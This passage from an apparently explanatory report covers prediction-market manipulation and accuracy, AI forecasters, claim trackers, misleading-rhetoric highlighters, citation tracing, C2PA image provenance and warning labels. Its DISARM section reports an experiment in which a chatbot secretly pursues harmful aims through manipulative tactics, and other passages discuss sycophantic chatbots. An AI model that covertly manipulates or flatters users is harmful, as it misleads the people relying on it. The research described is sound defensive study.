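Here q is the number of contracts the market maker has sold on each outcome, and b determines how much money it takes to move the price. A trader pays the difference between the cost after her purchase and the cost before it. The price of an outcome is exp(q/b) for that outcome divided by the sum of exp(q/b) over all outcomes.

In a market with two outcomes, Yes and No, and b set to $100, both prices start at 50% and the cost function starts at 100 × ln 2, or $69.30. A manipulator who wants to raise the Yes price to 80% has to buy 100 × ln 4, or about 139, Yes contracts. This raises the cost function to 100 × ln 5, or $160.90, and she pays the difference of $91.60. If the true chance of Yes is still 50%, her contracts are worth $69.30 on average, so she expects to lose $22.30. A second trader can return the price to 50% by buying the same number of No contracts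 for $47.00. Those are also worth $69.30 on average, so he expects to gain the $22.30 she expects to lose.

Small distortions cost far less. Pushing the same market from 50% to 55% costs $10.50, with an expected loss of only 50 cents. A trader who spots the mistake can also expect to gain only 50 cents, which is hardly worth the time it takes to check.

### Attempts to distort prices

Early research suggested that prediction markets withstand manipulation. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, other traders expected manipulators to place biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can make prices more accurate on average, because the chance to profit from a manipulator gives other traders a reason to become informed.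 This result assumes that the other traders don't know what price the manipulator is aiming for. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) later reported laboratory evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation.

The largest test outside a laboratory also found that distortions can last. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in some markets, down by 5 points in others, and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

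The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so correcting the price would have earned other traders very little. After a week, markets with an above-median number of traders had undone 33% of the push, compared with 17% for the rest. A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results, but those markets were small too, and the average bet was about $16. The experiment is good evidence against trusting a price set by a few dozen traders, but weak evidence about a presidential market with billions of dollars in it.

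Manipulation can also do damage without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using market prices. Managers who suspected manipulation underused the prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Paying for a number in the news

A manipulator may accept a loss if journalists quote the distorted price. Polymarket has an exclusive arrangement with Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, and rival markets supply data to CNN, CNBC and Fox. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, compared 173.7 million trades with news coverage from 2024 and 2025. They looked for price moves of at least 5 points that came with a burst of one-sided trading. In the days after such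 a move, articles quoted the market's odds about a third more often than usual for that market. A news event may have caused both the trading and the articles, so this doesn't show that traders can get more coverage by moving the price.

Markets that were cheap to move were poor targets for manipulation because journalists rarely quoted them. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a typical five-point move took $5,171 of trading, and journalists quoted the market within a week of only 0.55% of such moves. In the most prominent fifth, a typical move took $56,927 of trading, and journalists quoted the market within a week of 6.93% of them. Dividing the amount of trading by the chance of a quotation gives $0.7–1.0 million per quotation at every level of prominence.

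However, a trader who moves a price doesn't lose all that money, because she holds contracts that may pay out. Under Hanson's rule, her expected loss from pushing a price from 50% to 55% is about 5% of what she spends. Polymarket doesn't use that rule, but if the proportion were similar there, a quotation would cost roughly $40,000. A quotation that wouldn't otherwise have appeared would cost several times more, because journalists would have quoted many of these markets anyway.

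This is probably poor value for a campaign that only wants votes. AI persuasion costs an estimated $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, so $40,000 would win over 530 to 830 people. One mention of a candidate's odds is unlikely to persuade as many. A distorted price could be worth much more if it led donors to believe that a candidate could win or led a rival to withdraw. It would also matter more near 50%, where a small move changes who appears to be the favourite. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a public signal can change what many people do at once, even if it directly persuades very few of them.

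Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that journalists treat a prediction market price more like a quotation from a source than like a measurement. An article would give the market's name, the exact wording of the contract, the time, the recent trading volume, and whether the price had just moved in an unusual burst of trading.

### How accurate election markets are

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that four large betting markets forecast the 2024 presidential race more accurately than three poll-based models in the last month of the race. It compared their daily forecasts using the Brier score, where lower is better. Kalshi and the other three markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Kalshi also scored better in each of the seven battleground states than the models that covered those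 states.

This is less evidence than it seems. Someone who had given Donald Trump a 58% chance every day would have scored 0.176, and someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. The national comparison therefore mostly shows that the markets leaned towards Trump, the models didn't, and he won. He also won all seven battleground states, so those results were not seven independent tests. In 24 House races where Kalshi's contracts attracted less than $250,000 in total, the market scored 0.241 and the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. This again suggests that thin markets are less reliable. (Kalshi supplied much of the data.)

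Crane and Strumpf had better evidence against the common objection that a market can't be accurate if its traders don't resemble voters. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, apparently to support her rather than to forecast the result. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which side they bet on was unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

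Prediction markets had a weaker record in the 2026 midterms. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that they did no better than election forecasts for most of the race, but did better near the end as polls became stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that a poll-based model had the best record over the whole campaign. Morris runs that model, but he concedes that the markets did better late in the race, as the newspaper found. Earlier in the year, elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin had also gone against the markets' predictions, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). A few such misses don't prove much, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time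 in ten.

Markets may therefore add little where good polls exist. They are probably more useful where there is no other public forecast, as in many wars and diplomatic disputes, but outsiders then have less to check the price against.

### Insiders, fake trades and disputed results

Trading on secret information can make a price more accurate. In April 2026, American prosecutors brought the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. They accused an Army master sergeant of using classified information about the US operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 on Polymarket, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). If the accusation is true, the sergeant's trades moved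 the price towards the truth, but they could also have warned the other side. Ordinary traders may quit if they expect to keep losing to insiders, which would leave fewer people to correct later distortions.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Large, well-timed bets stand out, but small ones are harder to interpret. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*). Such bets could come from a leak or from a few lucky guesses.

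In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busier than it is. Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years. High trading volume is therefore weaker evidence that a price is reliable.

A trader can also change the result instead of the price. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract on whether Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Some traders apparently bought the contract and then traded enough Bitcoin in the last ten seconds to tip the result. The researchers classed the periods with the largest last-second bursts of Bitcoin trading as suspicious. When a burst went against a side the market had given a 90–100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2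 million in the suspicious periods, mostly from ordinary traders. The usual defence is for other traders to bet on the more probable result, but here they lose to someone who changes it. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, and the manipulation largely disappeared.

Other contracts fail because people disagree about what happened. In 2025, traders put more than $200 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a matching black jacket and trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who vote on disputed Polymarket results, decided that he had not worn a suit. *Price as Focal Point* points out that someone who can influence such decisions can shape what a market appears to show without placing large trades.

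In the United States, federal commodities law covers event contracts on exchanges like Kalshi and requires that they not be easy to manipulate (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, 2026). But state and federal authorities are still in conflict over who may regulate these markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission is also watching for insider trading, particularly in contracts on company earnings (Stephanie, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*, 2026).

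### AI forecasters

AI systems could do much of the work of correcting prices. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still led ForecastBench, a regularly updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. In a 2025 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. Models have since improved so much that the best have probably caught up with the best humans on questions like these. People with local knowledge may keep an advantage where little of the evidence is written down.

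Cheap, skilled AI forecasters would help most in small markets. A person won't spend an hour checking a price to earn 50 cents, but one of these forecasters might do it for a few cents. A manipulator would then have to outspend thousands of automated traders, even on an obscure question.

This protection weakens if most traders run similar models, because they will make similar mistakes. Suppose the price is the average of 100 traders' estimates, each typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the price is typically wrong by only 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is typically wrong by about 9 points, which is little better than one trader's estimate. Someone could also mislead all the traders at once by planting a false report in a source they all read.

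AI traders built on similar models might make deliberate price manipulation harder, however. In simulations by Rasooly and Rozzi, prices recovered better when traders already held similar beliefs, because they all recognised the same distortion. But prices recovered less when traders treated the current price as evidence, and not at all when they adopted it as their own estimate. AI traders that search the web will often find the market price, so their designers should have them forecast before they see it.

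An independent forecast may also help a market's price recover from manipulation. In the Manifold experiment, 47% of the push was reversed within a week in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

Prediction markets also need traders who disagree. Crane and Strumpf cite a theorem which implies that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would not trade. If every trader used the same model and data, the price might barely move even when the model was wrong.

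### Questions that markets can't settle

Markets work best on questions with a clear answer that arrives soon. If an AI adviser tells a user that a recession is almost certain next year, she can compare that claim with a market price of 25%. But markets are little help with most of the test cases. No contract can settle whether an assistant's praise was excessive, whether an evening on an endless feed was worthwhile, or whether a companion app should have let its user leave. The one-sided adviser could also quote only the accurate market prices that support its argument.

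The choice of questions can also mislead. A site that lists 20 markets on crimes by immigrants and none on crimes by anyone else gives a slanted picture even if every price is right.

Prediction markets can leave errors uncorrected on distant questions because traders' money is tied up for years. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens in 2036 costs 60 cents, and a trader knows the true chance is 50%. She can buy the opposite side for 40 cents and expect to receive 50 cents ten years later. That is a return of about 2.3% a year, less than she would earn from a savings account paying 4%. Unless the market pays interest on her money, she has no financial reason to correct the ten-point error.

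### Conditional markets and causes

Voters and officials often want to know what a policy would cause, and an AI adviser may tell them confidently. Conditional markets seem to offer a check on its answer. In one market, traders bet on whether unemployment will be high if the government passes a stimulus, and in another they bet on whether it will be high if the government doesn't. Traders get their money back in whichever market's condition is not met.

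These prices can be accurate and still point to the wrong policy. Suppose that a recession has a 30% chance, and that traders know the following (invented) figures:

| Chance | In a recession | Without a recession |
|---|---|---|
| The government passes the stimulus | 90% | 10% |
| High unemployment with the stimulus | 60% | 5% |
| High unemployment without the stimulus | 80% | 10% |

The stimulus reduces the risk of high unemployment in both situations. But the government mostly passes it in recessions, so news that it has passed suggests the economy is in trouble. An accurate market would put the chance of high unemployment at 49% if the stimulus passes and 13% if it doesn't. A politician could quote these prices as proof that stimulus causes unemployment.

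If the government tossed a coin to decide, the prices would be 21.5% with the stimulus and 31% without, which correctly shows the benefit. Few governments would decide a major policy this way, but a company could randomise small decisions. Alternatively, officials could publish everything they know, let traders set the prices, and then decide immediately. This would reduce the problem, because traders would learn less about the economy from the decision.

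### Tracking what people have said

Pundits and politicians rarely bet on their claims, but their past statements can still show how far to trust them. Forethought proposes a reliability tracker, a browser tool that would show a public figure's record beside their latest statement. It would work in four steps:

1. Software collects the person's public statements.
2. An AI system picks out specific claims, records their dates and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
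3. It checks factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against whether the person kept them on time.
4. It produces a separate rating for each kind of claim, and lets users see the evidence behind it.

Separate ratings matter because someone can be reliable about one thing and not another. An executive may describe her company's current products accurately but regularly promise new ones two years earlier than they arrive.

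Many public claims are too vague to be scored as true or false. Forethought suggests scoring each plausible interpretation and taking a weighted average. Suppose a minister says that inflation will "come down soon". The tracker might give a weight of 50% to any fall within a year, 20% to any fall within three months, and 30% to a fall below 2% within a year. If inflation stays at 5% for eight months, then drops to 4% and stays there, only the first interpretation is true, and the claim scores 0.5. Choosing the weights takes judgement, so a biased model could favour one party by interpreting its claims generously. Scoring the same claims with the politicians' names swapped could detect this.

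Disputed facts are harder to handle. Forethought suggests marking them as controversial or letting users choose which sources to trust. The second option would probably attract more users, but each side could then choose sources that made its own politicians look honest.

Speakers could also improve their ratings by making only safe claims. A commentator who predicts that the president will still be in office next week will nearly always be right, while one who warns of an unexpected bank failure will often be wrong but may be much more useful. Forethought proposes tracking how interesting people's claims are as well as how accurate, and recording who deletes statements that turned out badly.

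A prediction market on the same question could supply a more exact measure. Suppose a commentator gives a bill a 70% chance when the market price is 40%, and the bill passes. Her Brier score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.36, so she earns a credit of 0.27. If the bill fails, she loses 0.33. Someone who predicts only what everyone already expects earns almost nothing. But few public figures state probabilities, and most of their claims have no market.

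A rating is also unreliable unless it is based on many claims. If a commentator gets 14 of 20 predictions right, her 70% success rate has a standard error of about 10 points, so she may be no better than a colleague who gets 60% right. Forethought expects a useful record to take between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims, and to cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Hundreds of dollars is too much for one curious reader, but a newspaper could easily afford it and share the result with all its readers.

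Someone can build an accurate record over many years and then lie when it matters most, much as the man in Gorin's example planned to. A speaker who misleads by selecting true facts would also get an excellent rating for factual accuracy. A new AI model has no record of its own, so readers would have to judge it by its maker's earlier models, which may have behaved differently.

People with poor ratings would have good reason to attack the tracker, sue its operators or launch a more lenient rival. Forethought recommends publishing the method and perhaps the individual assessments, so that anyone can check them. It also suggests starting with customers who already need this information, such as investors who trade on companies' statements. Companies report results every few months, so a tracker can check many of their claims much sooner than a politician's promises.

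## AI tools that check what people read

AI tools could check a text directly by marking misleading sentences or tracing claims back to the original evidence. This would help because a commentator's track record is little guide to whether a particular column misquotes a study, and most of what people read comes from authors with no track record. Related tools could show where a photograph came from.

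### Highlighting misleading rhetoric

Rhetoric highlighting marks sentences that are persuasive but misleading, much as a spellchecker underlines typing errors. In Forethought's sketch, the tool would work in five steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims, including ones it only implies.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from any sources the text cites, along with other background.
3. Classify possible problems, such as selective quotation, insinuation or loaded language.
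4. Estimate how serious each problem is.
5. Rank the problems and flag only those worth a reader's attention.

Suppose an article says that experts are horrified by a study showing that coffee destroys memory. The tool finds the study, which tested large doses of caffeine on 40 mice. It highlights the claim about memory and adds a one-line note saying that the study was done on mice. It might underline "horrified" faintly or leave it unmarked. The author could run the same tool before publishing and correct the sentence.

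Forethought roughly estimates that using an AI tool to check an hour of reading would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, at December 2025 prices. The estimate assumes that a person reads 600 sentences an hour and that the tool calls a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens per call, for a total of 3 million tokens. Few people would pay that much to check everything they read, although Forethought thinks five such calls per sentence is probably excessive.

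If readers shared the results, checking a popular text would cost very little per reader, as with notes on web pages. A chatbot's reply has only one reader, so private conversations would cost the most per reader to check.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing simple tool that highlights sentences that use any of 23 persuasion techniques. It is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The tool is not very accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found, is 41.8 out of 100 overall, and 23.7 if every technique counts equally. The tool is older than the best current language models, which would probably do better.

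### False alarms

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 sentences are manipulative, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 18 sentences correctly and 49 wrongly, so 73% of its flags would be wrong. Someone reading 600 sentences an hour would meet a wrong flag about every two minutes. If she spent half a minute checking each flag, she would spend about 34 minutes on all 67, including about 25 minutes on false alarms.

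For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of harmless sentences. A developer can lower the rate of wrong flags by making the detector more cautious. A stricter setting that caught only half the manipulative sentences but wrongly flagged just 0.5% of harmless ones would produce ten correct flags and about five wrong ones. Milner and colleagues let users set the strictness with a slider.

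Wrong flags can make readers distrust the detector or distrust accurate writing. A reader who looks into ten flags and finds seven wrong will sensibly start ignoring flags, including correct ones. If she ignores half of them, and the detector catches 90% of manipulative sentences, she heeds warnings about only 45%. Other readers believe the wrong flags and so doubt text that is accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which mistaken warnings had this effect.

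These tools will also make more mistakes on some kinds of writing than on others. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes a detector that was reliable for five of six propaganda techniques, but could raise false alarms when a writer merely relayed someone else's loaded language. Such a tool might therefore flag a careful news report for quoting an inflammatory speech, and the reporter's readers might conclude that the tool was biased.

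The calculation also assumes that somebody knows which 20 sentences are manipulative. Developers train and test a detector on examples that people have labelled, so it inherits the labellers' view of manipulation. The detector will flag the frightening anti-smoking advert if the labellers counted any influence that bypasses reason as manipulation, but not if they counted only hidden influence. A more capable model will match the labels more closely, whether or not the labels are right.

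A highlighter can avoid some of these disputes by adding facts instead of accusations. If an article says that a food doubles the risk of a disease, the highlighter could add that the risk rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The reader could check this, and it would help her more than labelling the claim a manipulative appeal to fear, which would start an argument about whether the fear is justified.

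### Tracing a claim to its evidence

People can usually agree more easily on whether a source supports a claim than on whether a sentence is manipulative. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers wrote that recent studies recommended running three focus groups. One of the studies they cited had only counted how many groups other researchers used and recommended nothing. The researchers who did that study later found the same kind of error in about half of 205 articles that cited their work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also cite a review of medical journals which estimated that about a quarter of quotations were inaccurate.

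*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the check in three stages. A language model first rewrites the claim, keeping only what the citation is supposed to support. It then searches the full text of the source for up to ten relevant sentences. Finally, a classifier decides whether the citation is accurate or contains a minor or major error. Rewriting the claim improved the results of all 18 classifiers tested, mainly because it helped the model find better evidence.

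Current models are good at detecting incorrect citations but worse at identifying the type of error. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 1,453 citations. All of them scored above 89 out of 100 on F1 for separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but the best scored only 60 when it also had to name the type of error. The first task was easier than it would be in practice because the models received the relevant passage instead of having to find it, and people had created most of the errors on purpose. Nearly half of the incorrect citations had no support at all in the passage, and these were the easiest to detect. Models were much worse at recognising claims that went slightly further than their source, which are an easy way to mislead people.

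Checking one citation may not reach the original evidence, because the source may itself be repeating someone else. Forethought's provenance tracer would continue backwards:

1. Break the document into single claims, and mark which are new and which come from elsewhere.
2. Follow the citation for each borrowed claim, then that source's own citations, until the trail reaches the original data.
3. Rate each link, looking for weak sources, conflicts of interest and groups of papers that only cite one another.
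4. Show the reader the whole chain, and let people object to particular links.

*Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a language model checks each citation to see whether the later paper represents the earlier one accurately. This could have helped with a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which was cited for decades as evidence that opioids carry little risk of addiction. The letter was about hospital patients, and a tracer could show a doctor where in the chain of citations that detail was lost.

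If a tool judges each link in a five-link chain correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole chain right only 77% of the time. Some tools also approve links too readily. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether checkers could trace numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable claims, but also accepted 19 of 53 that weren't traceable. A stricter program accepted only seven of those. Among the claims set aside for the final test, 51 of the 52 that both checkers accepted were traceable, but requiring both to agree left almost half of the traceable ones unapproved. A tool this strict should label claims it doesn't approve "not traced" instead of "false".

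An AI system's answer is hard to trace if the system doesn't reveal its sources. Forethought suggests treating such answers as weak evidence, which would give AI companies a reason to show where their systems' claims come from.

### Signed records for images and video

Photographs don't come with citations. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to media files. In outline, C2PA's system works like this:

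1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator records how it made or changed the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if someone altered the file.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. The record travels inside the file. An invisible watermark can help people find a stored copy if the record gets lost.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and shows the history.

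A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, the signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is genuine. A camera would sign a photograph of actors staging a riot. A caption can also give a false place or time for a real riot, although the signed record might then help to expose the falsehood.

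A missing record means very little because records are optional, and screenshots and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In mid-2026, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, found records in 15 of 6,845 images it had collected online, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*.

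The standard also has security flaws. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, showed that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp without detection. Approved verification programs also don't have to check whether a manufacturer has cancelled a signing certificate. Nikon cancelled a certificate after somebody showed how to make one of its cameras sign an AI-generated image. Months later, one approved program still reported the image's signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues consider C2PA promising, but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

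Platforms often ignore records that are present. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported posting more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Most of the platforms had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. IPTC explains that part of the problem is mismatched formats, since Meta's image generator used one kind of tag, OpenAI's and Google's used another, and most of the platforms read only one of the two. Companies could fix this fairly easily by writing and reading both.

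Better records could also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker secretly sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters. Her editing software asked for her name when she installed it, and she fears that the file could identify her even though she never used AI. A safe system would have to let people prove how a file was made without revealing who made it.

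### Warning labels

A tool that finds a problem also has to warn people about it effectively. Warnings from fact-checkers reduce people's belief in false posts and their willingness to share them, but usually only modestly. When a platform labels only some false posts, people also find the unlabelled posts more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which this happened even after people had learned how the labelling worked. If a tool labels 60 of 100 false posts, it may therefore make the other 40 more convincing.

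Labels that say AI made an image have a similar problem. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which these labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true. People may also engage less with labelled posts, which *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI.

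General warnings do little against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective. But they felt just as well understood, were about as sure that they were in the right, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. Some may have accepted that the chatbot flattered people in general while believing that it was right about them.

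### DISARM

A more specific warning worked much better in an experiment from October 2026. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface, DISARM, that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation. 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make risky decisions.

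About half the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click to see the exact phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label.

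People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less and were less inclined to follow its advice. But they challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they carried on the conversation without any resistance.

DISARM took its tags directly from the tactic and aim that the chatbot had to choose before writing each reply. A real tool would not have access to those choices. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately. A language model agreed with them barely more often than chance would predict. The experiment shows that accurate warnings can protect people, but nobody has yet built a detector that could supply them.

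No participants talked to an honest chatbot. Some may have resisted manipulation mainly because a notice had told them to be suspicious. If so, DISARM might also have turned them against good advice that it flagged by mistake. A follow-up study could test this by giving half the participants an honest adviser and including a few incorrect tags.

DISARM may have worked better than the flattery banner because it revealed the chatbot's goal and pointed to particular sentences. In the political experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people a chatbot's secret instructions also halved the chatbot's effect. Companies could disclose such instructions without a detector, but a company that wants to manipulate its users won't disclose them voluntarily.

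### Teaching people the tactics in advance

Teaching people to recognise manipulation doesn't require a tool to judge each message. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) summarises research in which brief lessons about common manipulation techniques helped people recognise those techniques, tell true claims from false ones and share more carefully. A 2010 review of many experiments, which the DISARM study used in its planning, found that advance warnings and practice arguments increased resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the typical person who received them would be more resistant than roughly 65% of those who didn't.

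These results may not carry over to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson about AI failed to stop people relying too much on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. A lesson can teach someone to spot false urgency, but the most persuasive chatbots mainly supply long lists of factual claims, and a reader can't recognise an invented statistic by its style. Teaching can also cause false alarms. A teenager who learns that appeals to fear are a trick may dismiss an anti-smoking advert.

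In July 2026 TikTok announced an in-app guide to AI content and a seat on C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Recognising AI-generated videos is useful, but it won't help viewers judge whether a video is misleading.

### Whether cheap checking would make honesty pay

Forethought expects these tools to do most of their good by changing what people are willing to publish. Its argument has roughly these steps:

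1. AI makes checking cheap, so more lies come to light.
2. Audiences punish people whose lies come to light.
3. So lying becomes more costly on average.
4. People lie less when lying costs them more.
5. So public statements become more honest.

Lying is worthwhile when the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose a company gains 10 by exaggerating what its product can do, and loses 50 if customers find out. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected penalty is only 5, so the company benefits from lying on average. Above 20%, the expected penalty is more than 10, which is enough to deter it.

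A tool that catches lies deters companies from lying only if enough customers see its flags and believe them. Suppose a tool catches 90% of lies, 30% of customers use it, and half of those believe it. Suppose also that a company would lose 50 if every customer learned of its lie, and proportionally less if fewer did. Its expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 6.75, and lying is still profitable. If a platform showed the flags to 80% of customers, the expected loss would rise to 18.

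Wrongly flagging true statements weakens the deterrent further because it punishes honest companies too. Suppose a tool exposes 30% of lies but also discredits 15% of true statements. A company then expects to lose 15 if it lies and 7.5 if it is honest, so lying adds only 7.5 to its expected penalty. That is less than the gain of 10, so a company still gains by lying even though the tool exposes more than 20% of lies.

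The penalty for lying also depends on how common lying already is. Forethought compares honesty with corruption, and says that people think a lie is worth investigating and punishing where nearly everyone is honest, but nobody is shocked where everyone lies. Suppose a lie earns a company 10, and exposure costs it 50 in an honest industry but 12 in a dishonest one. Deterring lies then requires exposing 20% of them in the honest industry and 83% in the dishonest one. A tool that exposed 40% of lies could keep the honest industry honest, but it wouldn't reform the dishonest one. Forethought thinks new technology can push a society toward honesty or dishonesty, which is a reason to build good tools early.

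### Whether audiences punish exposed lies

The evidence is weakest for the second step. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), showed Americans corrections of false statements that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but didn't change how they felt about him. A politician with loyal voters may lose almost no support when a lie is exposed, in which case fact-checking won't deter him from lying.

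Politicians may still fear exposure. In an experiment during the 2012 campaign, Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent some American state legislators letters about the damage fact-checkers could do to their reputations. Those legislators were less likely than the others to have the accuracy of their statements challenged later. But few legislators in either group were challenged, so the evidence is weak.

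The argument is more convincing for people whose audience would lose money by believing their false claims. An investor has a strong reason to drop an analyst who misquotes company accounts, and a scientist who misreports other people's results may lose the trust of colleagues. The argument fails for an anonymous account that can start again under another name, and it is weak for the one-sided adviser, which tells no lies.

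### Adoption and control

Forethought accepts that most people won't look for such tools. People might buy them for protection, as they buy antivirus software. Platforms and browsers could also build them in, or experts could use them on everyone's behalf. Few people look at weather satellite data, but nearly everyone benefits from the forecasts. Similarly, a newspaper could check its articles before publication, and legislative staff could check a lobbyist's briefing.

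Professionals are already interested in these tools. Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference and found that about 61% used the team's tool often or very often, although such a conference attracts the people most likely to use it. Ordinary users also ask for checks when it takes no effort. On X, they can summon the chatbots Grok and Perplexity in a reply to a post, and He, Horne and Nevo cite preliminary research that found growing demand for this from both Republicans and Democrats. The same research linked the chatbots' arrival to less use of community notes, which require agreement between people with opposing views, so the convenience of chatbots may draw people away from the notes.

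Relying on platforms gives them power over what gets checked. Their patchy labelling of AI images shows that they may not check content well even after promising to. A platform could also check its critics more strictly than its advertisers. Outsiders could test for this by submitting the same claim under different names, as testers do with AI models, but they would need access to the tool and a record of what it flags.

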